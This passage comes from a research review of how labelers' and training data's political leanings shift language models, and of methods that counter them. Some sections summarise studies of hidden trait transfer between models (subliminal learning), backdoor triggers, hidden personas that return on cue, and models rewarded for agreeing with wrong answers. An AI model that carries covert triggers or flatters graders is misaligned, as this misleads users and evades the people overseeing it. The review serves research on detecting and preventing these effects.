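GPT-4.1 might already contain these associations, and a hint might be enough to elicit them. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. This technique, few-shot prompting, doesn't change the model's internal numbers. They repeated the test with five random selections of answers.

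On new economics questions, examples in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's answers almost as much as fine-tuning did. The model started at 0.54 on the scale. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved it to 0.32, and fine-tuning on right-leaning answers moved it to 0.31. With left-leaning answers, prompting moved it to 0.76 and fine-tuning to 0.80.

On the ten other subjects, the results depended on which way the examples leaned. On average, left-leaning examples moved the model 0.15 to the left, about three-quarters as far as fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved it only 0.01 to the right, compared with about 0.2 for fine-tuning. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples moved it 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it to the right.

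Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. Their right-leaning results give this little support, because a developer who used it to screen a labeler's economics answers would have missed most of the rightward shift. They also interpret the gap between the two methods as amplification by fine-tuning, but the prompt contained five answers while fine-tuning used 200, four times each, so some of the gap may come from the number of examples.

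### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and 85 about extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each reply from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). The last column of the table comes from a separate test with eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", each asked 20 times.

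| Training material | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts | Extreme replies to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-leaning musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |

Two models answered questions on subjects that no training answer had mentioned. The model trained on right-leaning economics was asked for its opinion of Black people, and it attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination. The model trained on left-leaning economics was asked to make the best case for violent revolution, and it argued that real redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

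An inferred political identity doesn't explain all of these scores. Training on right-leaning economics made the model almost as willing to produce extreme left-wing content as training on left-leaning economics did, and training on balanced economics raised the score on right-wing prompts as much as training on right-leaning economics. Some of the increase may have occurred because the training weakened, in general, the restraint that OpenAI had trained into GPT-4.1. Many of the 170 prompts also encourage an extreme reply, for instance by asking the model to argue one side.

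The open questions avoid that pressure, and on these the right-leaning model stands out. Its rate reached 70 percent when the question was about Jewish people. However, the eight questions concern ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, where right-wing extremism is easy to recognize. None is about landlords or revolution, subjects that might reveal left-wing extremism. The gap between 28 percent and 1 percent is therefore no evidence that right-leaning training is more dangerous. The rate also depended on tone, falling from 28 to 2 percent when Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chatbot's usual style but kept the content.

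### Why "balanced" answers moved the model right

The balanced answers were meant as a control. The one on the tax question, for example, weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. But the model trained on these answers moved right on all ten unrelated subjects, by 0.02 to 0.11, about a quarter as far as the model trained on right-leaning answers. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's starting position.

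A model that leans left will move right if its trainer succeeds in making it neutral, so the direction of the movement can't show whether the trainer was biased. On new economics questions, balanced training moved GPT-4.1 right from 0.54, slightly left of the middle of the scale, to 0.50. Gemma 3 also moved right on the unrelated subjects, from 0.58 to 0.52. On the Pew questions, the balanced model's answers became more similar to those of both parties, and more so for Republicans, but they remained closer to Democrats'.

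The midpoint doesn't prove neutrality, because it is only the GPT-4.1 judge's estimate. The style of the answers also had an effect. The same balanced content written in chatbot style moved the model by 0.04 or less on every subject, and a balanced set about practical business finance had almost no effect. The model may associate economists' academic prose with authors somewhat to the right of its usual replies, so a labeler who weighed every argument fairly could still shift a chatbot by writing in that style.

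### Sports teams and musical taste

If a model infers an identity from its training answers, a few answers about regional taste might be enough to shift its political views. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every training example asked for the model's favorite sports team and gave only a team's name as the answer. One copy was trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

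He asked each model nine political questions and recorded how much probability it gave to each rating from 0 to 9. The original model gave more than 95 percent probability to a single rating on eight of the nine questions. The two fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and their ratings were sometimes several points away from the original's. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5, and occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original gave 9. But they resembled each other on most questions, and neither moved consistently toward one party, since both became more favorable to gun rights and to abortion.

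The two models changed in similar ways, so the cause is probably something the datasets shared. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions, which the original usually denies having. They may also have become less coherent. When he asked them to explain their unusual ratings, some replies contradicted or retracted the rating, and one explained a rating on abortion with a remark about taco ingredients. A third copy trained on equally short answers with no regional pattern would have helped separate these explanations.

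Training a model on answers about taste can shift its politics when the answers reveal more about the person. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversations about music. In one set, the speaker prefers country because hip-hop doesn't feel real, and wants children to hear songs without filthy lyrics. In the other, the speaker calls hip-hop the most inventive genre of the past fifty years. The first set moved the model right on unrelated political subjects and the second moved it left, about as clearly as the economics answers had. A third pair, which contrasted a classical music snob with a defender of popular taste, gave mixed results. The snob's answers moved the model right on personal relationships but left on the environment.

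A model may therefore need enough detail to recognize a familiar political type, which a team's name does not provide. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models, training settings and questions. If it is right, the reasons and phrasing in a trainer's example answer can pass on more than its conclusion.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

The experiments so far used question-and-answer pairs written for the purpose. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used existing reference works instead. They fine-tuned copies of two Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia, which volunteers edit, or Grokipedia, which the company xAI produces with its Grok model. Both collections covered the same 52,304 subjects.

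The researchers measured political lean through debate. Another language model played a user with an assigned political outlook and argued for a position over five turns, and a panel of models judged whether the tested model accepted the argument. In one version, users with opposed outlooks defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase as a burden on workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it as an overreach by the state. Across four models without the encyclopedia training, the left-wing user's argument was still 13.6 percentage points more likely to succeed than the right-wing user's.

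The smaller Qwen3 model was 13.1 points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less likely after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. Elbouanani and colleagues used the same questions, user profiles and debate procedure throughout, so the choice of encyclopedia caused the difference.

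The experiments cannot isolate the effect of political slant, because volunteers write Wikipedia and a language model writes Grokipedia, and the two probably differ in style and accuracy as well as politics. Elbouanani and colleagues cite a separate comparison that found Grokipedia's content and sources to be further right than Wikipedia's, which fits the direction of the change. They also caution that their models do not reproduce the Grok chatbot. A gap near zero is not necessarily the right target, since the evidence on a disputed fact may favor one side.

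Reference text alone moved the model's lean, without any ratings from labelers, as the pretraining explanation from the first section predicts. The result also supports Bowman's view that later training can change what a model absorbed earlier, since a comparatively small collection of articles erased a lean the model had picked up in pretraining on a vast amount of text.

### Reward models trained on true statements

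Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a developer can avoid political bias by rewarding only the truth. They used four collections of true and false statements, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts. On each collection, they trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, to score true statements above false ones.

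The twelve reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the twelve gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and larger models usually showed a larger gap. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favored the left-leaning statements.

Fulay and colleagues largely ruled out political content in the training data as the cause of the lean. It made up about 2 percent of the misconceptions collection and less than 1 percent of the others, and they removed what they found before training. They then tested whether style could be the cause. If false statements in the training data used "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could give both lower scores. They trained a very simple model that saw only sequences of three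 words. It reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, which a language model had written, but showed no clear relation to it on the other three collections. They did not identify the source of the lean.

Several explanations remain possible. The reward models may have learned quirks of the data instead of truth, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more plausible or more like encyclopedia entries. Some left-leaning statements may also be better supported. On climate change, for example, a statement that accepts the scientific consensus would count as left-leaning. A reward model that scored it higher would be correct, so it would have a lean but not a bias, as this report uses those terms.

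No single explanation neatly fits the results by topic. The truth-trained models favored the left most clearly on labor unions, but they favored the right on taxation and the death penalty. They showed no statistically significant skew on the minimum wage. Whether to have a death penalty is largely a question of values, so greater accuracy can hardly explain the models' preference for one side.

In a later experiment, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on scientifically accurate answers about food safety, and it moved 0.03 to the right on their political scale. The shift is small, and they measured it in a chatbot's replies rather than a reward model's scores. The model also started left of the midpoint, as it had before the balanced economics training. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that training on facts generally moves a model left. Fulay and colleagues left open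 whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for other goals.

### When the trainer is a model

A careful reader could have found the slant in most of the training material in the experiments above, but may not be able to when one model trains another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model is told that it loves cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards anything except numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, although no training example mentions an animal.

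The numbers can carry this information because the teacher's instructions slightly change which ones it picks. Cloud and colleagues argued that a student that starts with the same weights as the teacher will become more like the teacher overall when it learns to imitate any of the teacher's output. In their experiments, the preference did not pass between models that started with different weights.

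In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small open models. They counted how often a student came to favor the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group trained on number lists from an unbiased teacher. The last column shows how much the probability of naming the animal typically rose among those students.

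| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is thus not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without it. Tang and colleagues also found that much of the signal could come from how often the teacher used each number. They drew new lists at random, preserving only these frequencies. Pythia models trained on the new lists still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. In OLMo, another model family, the figure was only 5 to 36 percent.

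Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained the full model. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model named the wolf in 9 percent of its replies before training. Afterward, it did so in 50 percent when the test included the same opening instruction as the training examples, and in 13 percent when it did not. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gives the teacher its preference. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect with full training in a far smaller model than Nief and colleagues used, so the choice of models and settings may explain the disagreement.

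These preferences concern animals, and a political outlook may not pass in the same way. If it does, that matters most where a developer uses a model to train closely related models, as Anthropic does with Claude. Successive versions may differ in their pretraining, which would weaken the effect. Tang and colleagues point to another common practice, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. In their tests, this method passed on preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. If a political lean can pass this way, checking the training text for bias would not reveal it.

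### Ratings from different groups of people

Language models wrote most of the material in these experiments, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used judgments from people in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. They then used direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, to train separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants.

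Copies of the model trained on different groups' ratings differed only slightly. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between White and Black raters was 4.7 points on emotional awareness, and the difference between women and men was 3.4 points on toxicity. The training method mattered more. Direct preference optimization reduced toxicity about eight times as much as an alternative form of reinforcement learning.

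Members of the same group often disagreed, which probably helps explain why the differences were modest. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Each reply had only about three raters, so the liberal and conservative training sets could not have covered exactly the same replies, and part of the difference between the models may be due to chance.

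Whether one model is "better" than another also depends on the standard used to judge emotional awareness, and no accepted truth determines which standard is correct. Conservatives had rated the replies as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so the two groups seem to have applied different standards. The experiment shows that a group's lean can pass to a model through ratings, but not that either group taught its models a factual error.

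### Trainers who try to be fair

Part of the economics study used material closer to an ordinary trainer's work. Graham and colleagues made right-leaning and left-leaning versions of 62 answers to practical business questions, about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts. Training on these moved GPT-4.1 about three-quarters as far as the academic answers did. Training on 50 answers to workplace questions, in the style of a human resources consultant, moved it left about 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

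Graham and colleagues describe the slant in these sets as incidental to the task. They designed the workplace answers to treat individual complaints as evidence of problems in the whole organization, though a consultant might regard those answers as good practice. The result shows that a professional style can carry a political lean that its users may not notice, but not how often real consultants write that way or how strongly their writing leans.

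Real training also mixes material from many sources. When Graham and colleagues added one neutral answer on programming or everyday tasks for each economics answer, the leftward shift fell by about half but remained on all ten subjects. The rightward shift nearly vanished and was statistically significant on only two. InstructGPT's training was even more mixed, and one labeler's opinions about wages would have been a tiny part of it. Mixing dilutes one labeler's bias but, as in the error model, does little to reduce a bias that most labelers share.

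To measure what a fair-minded trainer passes on, researchers would have to recruit people with known leanings, ask them to judge disputed facts as accurately as they can, and train matched models on the results. To separate bias from lean, they could include questions with known answers that the trainers often get wrong. Ali and colleagues used matched models and human raters, but the raters judged tone rather than truth. The other experiments began with slanted or preselected material, so trainers had no chance to notice and correct a lean.

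## Training experiments: telling the model about the bias, and combining trainers

If a developer knows that a labeler favors higher minimum wages, discarding that labeler's answers would also discard whatever else the model could learn from them. The developer could instead keep the answers and add an evaluation label that records the bias, or combine them with answers from labelers who have different biases.

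### News articles with four labeled slants

*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* describes an early test of evaluation-conditioned training, a method that attaches an evaluation label to every training example. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on about 1,900 short news articles written by a language model. Each article was randomly assigned a strong left, center left, center right or strong right slant. The training prompts all asked for an unbiased article, even though every article was slanted.

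The first copy received only the prompts and articles. The second also received a label in each prompt that correctly described the article's slant. The third received one of the four labels at random in each prompt, so most of its labels were wrong. It served as a control, to show how much of any improvement came simply from having a label in the prompt.

The researchers then asked for articles on 200 new topics. They gave the second and third copies a label describing an unbiased evaluator, which neither copy had seen in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the bias of each article from 0 to 10.

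Bias scores for the correctly labeled copy were 53.9 percent lower than for the copy without labels and 41.8 percent lower than for the copy with shuffled labels. The judge failed none of the correctly labeled copy's articles for lack of objectivity, compared with 27 percent of the unlabeled copy's and 23 percent of the shuffled copy's.

If both percentages compare average scores, then on a scale where the unlabeled copy averages 100, the shuffled copy averages about 79 and the correctly labeled copy about 46. Nearly two-fifths of the improvement therefore came from mentioning an unbiased evaluator in the test prompt, which helped even after training on random labels, and the rest came from accurate labels.

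All these scores depend on how one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates bias. The researchers checked its ratings against a sample of the test data, but if it tends to rate a mild left slant as neutral, articles with that slant would have scored well. The scores also measure only which way an article leans, not whether it is true.

### Whether the labels only repaired the damage

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B passed the objectivity test 97.5 percent of the time when given the unbiased label. A commenter on the post objected that the method might only recover an ability that training on biased articles had destroyed.

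The researchers agreed that this was technically true of their experiment. They had meant it to represent a developer who wants to teach a model to write articles but has only badly biased ones, and they had exaggerated the bias so that a small experiment would show an effect. They added that no experiment could prove the method takes a model beyond the best available judge, because the proof would require a better judge, which the developer could have used for training.

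This is a reasonable defense of the design, but the experiment did not measure whether the slanted articles taught the model anything useful. If they don't, a developer whose model already writes balanced articles should not train it on them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports a larger repeat with Llama 3.1 8B and five training runs per condition. This time the slant was in the quality of the help. Under a progressive label, the training data gave strong responses to progressive requests and weak responses to conservative ones, and the reverse under a conservative label. The researchers tested the model on 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite sides, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides alike.

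| Version of the model | Pairs treated even-handedly | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Slanted training lowered the model's even-handedness by 32 points, and correct labels recovered 15 of them. But the fine-tuned model refused fewer requests than the original, which may be a benefit. The researchers call the results directional because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closely related model, wrote the training responses, and the judge may favor that style.

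### A test with right answers

The same researchers also tried the method on a task where the correct answer is known. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family must say whether the answer is correct. Training used a scoring program that imitated a grader who likes agreement. The model always earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, but earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the simulated grader was.

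Those rewards for agreeing average 1 point, so without a label the model gains nothing on average by correcting the user. With a label stating the grader's suggestibility, the model can learn that correcting the user earns more reward than agreeing when the grader is strict. In the final test, the label listed a suggestibility of 0 percent, lower than that of any grader used in training.

The correctly labeled models accepted wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels. The original model accepted 47.4 percent, so here the method improved on the original model rather than only undoing harm from training. The result was unreliable, however, because three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

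The labels also gave this developer information that a real one might lack. They identified the half of the training examples in which agreeing with a wrong answer earned less reward than correcting it. The developer could simply have trained on that trustworthy half. The original post acknowledges that the news experiment better shows why using labels might be preferable.

### Inaccurate and implausible labels

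The researchers discuss two further ways the method could fail. The first is that the label may describe the evaluator inaccurately. Suppose a label states that an evaluator favors higher minimum wages, when she actually distrusts any study funded by employers. The model might connect the label with her judgments about wages but still treat her distrust of employer-funded research on workplace safety as sound. The researchers accept that a model could learn such errors, but argue that it is still easier for people to describe accurately how they give feedback than to give feedback that reflects what they want.

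That argument is stronger for the addition task than for human labelers. The researchers set the imaginary grader's suggestibility, so they knew it exactly. A developer can record a labeler's political party, but would have to investigate how it affects her judgment of a particular study.

The second worry is that the model may discount the label, which the researchers call "rolling to disbelieve". No unbiased evaluator took part in training, and a model might have learned to use labels as clues to which real evaluator would judge its answer. It could then respond to "unbiased" by satisfying the real evaluator who best fits that description, including that evaluator's prejudices. The researchers reply that a label only needs to settle something the model is unsure about, and that when a label doesn't clearly point to a real evaluator, the model will probably rely more on the label's meaning.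 They remain uncertain, but their results show that small models do respond to unfamiliar labels on simple tasks.

The commenter also asked whether the model was going beyond its training or only filling a gap between known positions. The researchers answered that it did both, since "unbiased" lies between left and right but was less biased than anything in the training data. The training articles leaned in both directions, which may have made the middle easier to find. Real labelers might all lean the same way, a case neither version of the experiment tested.

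### Inoculation prompting

In a related method, inoculation prompting, the developer names an unwanted trait in the training prompt so that the model does not adopt it in general, then removes the instruction before using the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

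Tan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. A model told to speak Spanish already predicts Spanish words, so it needs little change to fit the examples. They also found early signs that the method reduces subliminal learning, the transfer of a teacher model's preferences through unrelated text.

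Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the method under the same name. One of their four tests resembles training on a biased labeler's ratings. They selected restaurant reviews so that all those that mentioned ambiance had high ratings and all the others had low ones. A model trained on these reviews learned to treat ambiance as a sign of a good rating, and its accuracy fell on reviews with the opposite pattern. When the training prompts told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead worked much worse, so the developer had to identify the false pattern in the data.

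Small changes in wording also mattered. In another test, the training data taught a model to agree with users about mathematics. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency, but the instruction was much less effective when it began with "Respond" instead. Wichers and colleagues found that, in four of five cases, prompts that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training also suppressed it better afterward, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

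It may be hard to write a prompt that brings out a political lean strongly enough. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because the model refused to comply. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasized market efficiency, its tone changed strongly, but its underlying ideology shifted less coherently. Such an inoculation prompt might therefore suppress a labeler's academic tone but leave much of the political lean.

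The developer must also decide which examples to inoculate. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait and giving clean examples neutral or contrary instructions. To apply this to labelers, the developer would have to sort slanted answers from fair ones. A developer who could do that reliably might be able to correct the slanted answers directly.

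### Suppressed traits that return

An inoculated model can still show the trait when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a liking for Wagner. Models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler in 31 percent of replies to questions in the format of those 90 answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name in at most 1 percent of replies when the instruction was absent, but the nine successfully inoculated models gave it in nearly all replies when the instruction was present.

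The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only with instructions very similar to that prompt.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer variant that uses an invented word as the cue. Negating the instruction often still produced the unwanted behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that revived a suppressed behavior more strongly put the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. This similarity predicted the revival better than similarity in the prompts' wording did.

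Researchers do not yet appear to have published a test of inoculation against a political or religious lean. Results for other traits suggest that a model inoculated with "You favor higher minimum wages" might show that lean again when a user writes "Do not favor higher minimum wages". Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out harmful replies in models inoculated while learning to write insecure code. A developer might well give a chatbot such an instruction to make it more accurate.

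*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a different approach to political slant, in which a judge model compares the chatbot's response with two others, one written to be left-wing and the other right-wing. The judge rates the chatbot's response from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), where 3 means balanced. A separate helpfulness score discourages vague answers that avoid a conclusion. The developer needs to know what left-wing and right-wing answers look like, but not which way any labeler leans.

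### Mixing and modeling labelers

The simplest way to combine trainers is to mix their answers, but this can leave one trainer's influence intact on particular subjects. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. A version of GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no harmful replies to the ordinary test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its replies were harmful.

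Political lean may behave differently, but the experiment gives another reason not to have one labeler answer every question about wages. The chatbot could keep a political lean on that subject even if it seemed balanced on everything else.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that learns to predict separately how each labeler would judge a new example. The developer then assigns seats on an imaginary jury to labelers with chosen characteristics. To judge a reply about the minimum wage, for instance, the developer might reserve six seats for labelers who favor an increase and six for labelers who oppose one.

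The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. If three juries' average accuracy scores for a reply were 55, 60 and 80, the verdict would be 60. Using the median limits the effect of one unusual jury.

This makes explicit a choice that majority voting hides. If 80 percent of the labelers in a dataset favor a higher minimum wage, a majority vote will usually follow them, while a jury can give both sides equal weight. As in the error model, equal weights cancel opposite biases of the same size, but not mistakes that all the labelers share.

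*Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) develops a related approach for subjective judgments. One part of the system predicts individual labelers' ratings, and another predicts which group a text is about. A developer can use these predictions to see how members of that group might rate the text, even when they are a minority of the labelers. This suits questions such as whether a joke is offensive, where the group's reaction is part of what the developer wants to know. On a factual question, group membership would help only if members knew more about the subject.

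### Rules from a public sample

A developer can invite the public to help write a chatbot's rules, as well as having labelers judge answers one at a time. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this in a project with Anthropic, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public proposed guidelines for a chatbot's behavior and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and fine-tuned a model to follow those principles.

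*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this public model performed as well as, or even better than, a model trained on the company's own rules. It also points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Voting may be a legitimate way to decide questions of value, but it can turn a common misconception into a rule when the question is factual.

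The developer also still influences the result at several points. If participants approve both "Tell the truth even if it offends people" and "Respect every religion's account of its own history", someone has to decide whether to combine these rules and which one applies to a question about the Exodus. The people who rewrite the rules may make these decisions or leave them to the model that rates the answers. *C3AI* observed that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained by Constitutional AI follows any particular principle. A popular rule about fairness might therefore have little effect on the chatbot's answers.

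### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking people about the answers themselves. On a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the chatbot's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as a fair account of their views.

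Because the survey question is "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", a person can approve an answer and still disagree with its conclusion. As an example, Stray had a small Llama model write three answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. He expected the one with arguments on both sides to do best, though he did not survey anyone. He suggests that even the best answer to such a divisive question might win only 20 percent approval from each side.

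Surveying people about every possible answer would be impractical, so Stray proposes training a model to predict each side's approval and using it much like a reward model. The prediction model could make mistakes, especially about groups that appear rarely in its data.

Stray argues that the method should also favor accuracy if people on both sides value it, because a side that noticed a factual error or missing evidence would withhold approval. This depends on at least one side noticing the problem. Suppose two groups of Christians disagree about whether printing did their religion more good than harm. One credits printing with giving ordinary believers access to scripture, and the other blames it for dividing the church. Both groups learned that Gutenberg invented movable type. The percentages below are invented.

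| Answer | First group approves | Second group approves | Level both reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits Gutenberg and describes only the benefits | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Credits Gutenberg and describes both views fairly | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Credits Chinese printers and describes both views fairly | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Only the third answer gets the invention right. It scores lower than the second because, in this example, one in five of the people who would approve the second answer think the correction is a mistake. The rule therefore selects the second answer, which is fair to both groups but wrong about Gutenberg. If respondents considered only whether the answer represented their views, the second and third answers might tie at 75 percent, and the rule would not favor the true one.

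Adding a third group could change the result. Suppose historians of Asian printing approve the second answer 10 percent of the time and the third 80 percent of the time. The lowest approval rate among the three groups is then 10 percent for the second answer and 60 percent for the third, so the true answer wins. But the developer would first have to realize that they needed historians of Asian printing for a question about Christianity.

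Stray considers choosing the sides perhaps the hardest part of his proposal. He thinks a survey may be able to consider only three to five groups, and he wants to include positions that many people hold or that have important consequences. In his view, a chatbot need not discuss the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the planet, but it should include the theory's best arguments when the user believes it. He bases this on equal respect for people and does not claim their views are equally well supported. His method is therefore better suited to presenting a dispute fairly than to deciding which side is right.

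### What the developer must know in advance

Each method depends on information that a developer may not have.

| Method | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Evaluation labels | How each trainer's judgments lean, and how to describe a better judge |
| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted trait, in words that bring it out in the model |
| Consistency training | What a slanted answer looks like on each side |
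| Jury learning | Which characteristics of labelers matter, and how many seats each group should have |
| Publicly sourced rules | Whom to ask, and how to turn their proposals into workable rules |
| Maximum equal approval | Which groups have a relevant view |

The claimed advantage of evaluation-conditioned training over inoculation is that a developer needs to know only how an answer will be evaluated, and the model can work out for itself which behaviors the evaluator wrongly rewards. The political experiments did not test this, because the labels stated the slant outright. A stricter test would use a label such as "judged by a retired accountant from Ohio" and leave the model to discover how that person's judgments differ from others'.

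Even then, the model could learn only from differences between evaluators. Suppose some labels describe religious trainers and others secular ones, and all these trainers wrongly credit Gutenberg. Their answers about printing would be the same under every label, just as they would be if Gutenberg really had been first, so the model would have no reason to connect the error with any kind of trainer. With the "unbiased" label, it may drop the opinions on which the trainers differ but still credit Gutenberg.

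The model could still correct the error if it had learned about Chinese printing in pretraining and the label prompted it to use that knowledge. The researchers hope for this kind of effect and could test for it by adding the same false statement to articles of all four slants, then checking whether the model still repeats it when given the "unbiased" label.

A broad description might also cover errors that the developer cannot list. Tan and colleagues trained a model to behave badly whenever a secret code appeared in the prompt. An inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying the code largely prevented this, while one that mentioned only unusual behavior was much less effective. The developer had to know what kind of problem to look for, but not the exact trigger. A label such as "written by someone with the common misconceptions of people educated in Europe"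 might work in the same way, if the model knows what those misconceptions are. Someone would still have to suspect that a European education was the source of the problem.

Testing the finished model does not remove this difficulty. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect political shifts on subjects they had not thought to include. Terry found unexpected political changes in his sports-team models, but only on subjects he had asked about. A developer who shares a mistaken belief with the trainers has little reason to ask about it, and may mark the chatbot's wrong answer as correct if the question does come up.

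## Studies of labelers: how much a trainer's background predicts

Disclosing a labeler's background helps a developer only if the background predicts how the labeler judges. If Democrats and Republicans rated replies about the minimum wage the same way, disclosing a labeler's party would give the model no useful information. Most research on this connection uses ratings of offensive language or everyday conduct, because people disagree about these subjects and some datasets record who gave each rating.

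### Whose judgments existing labels match

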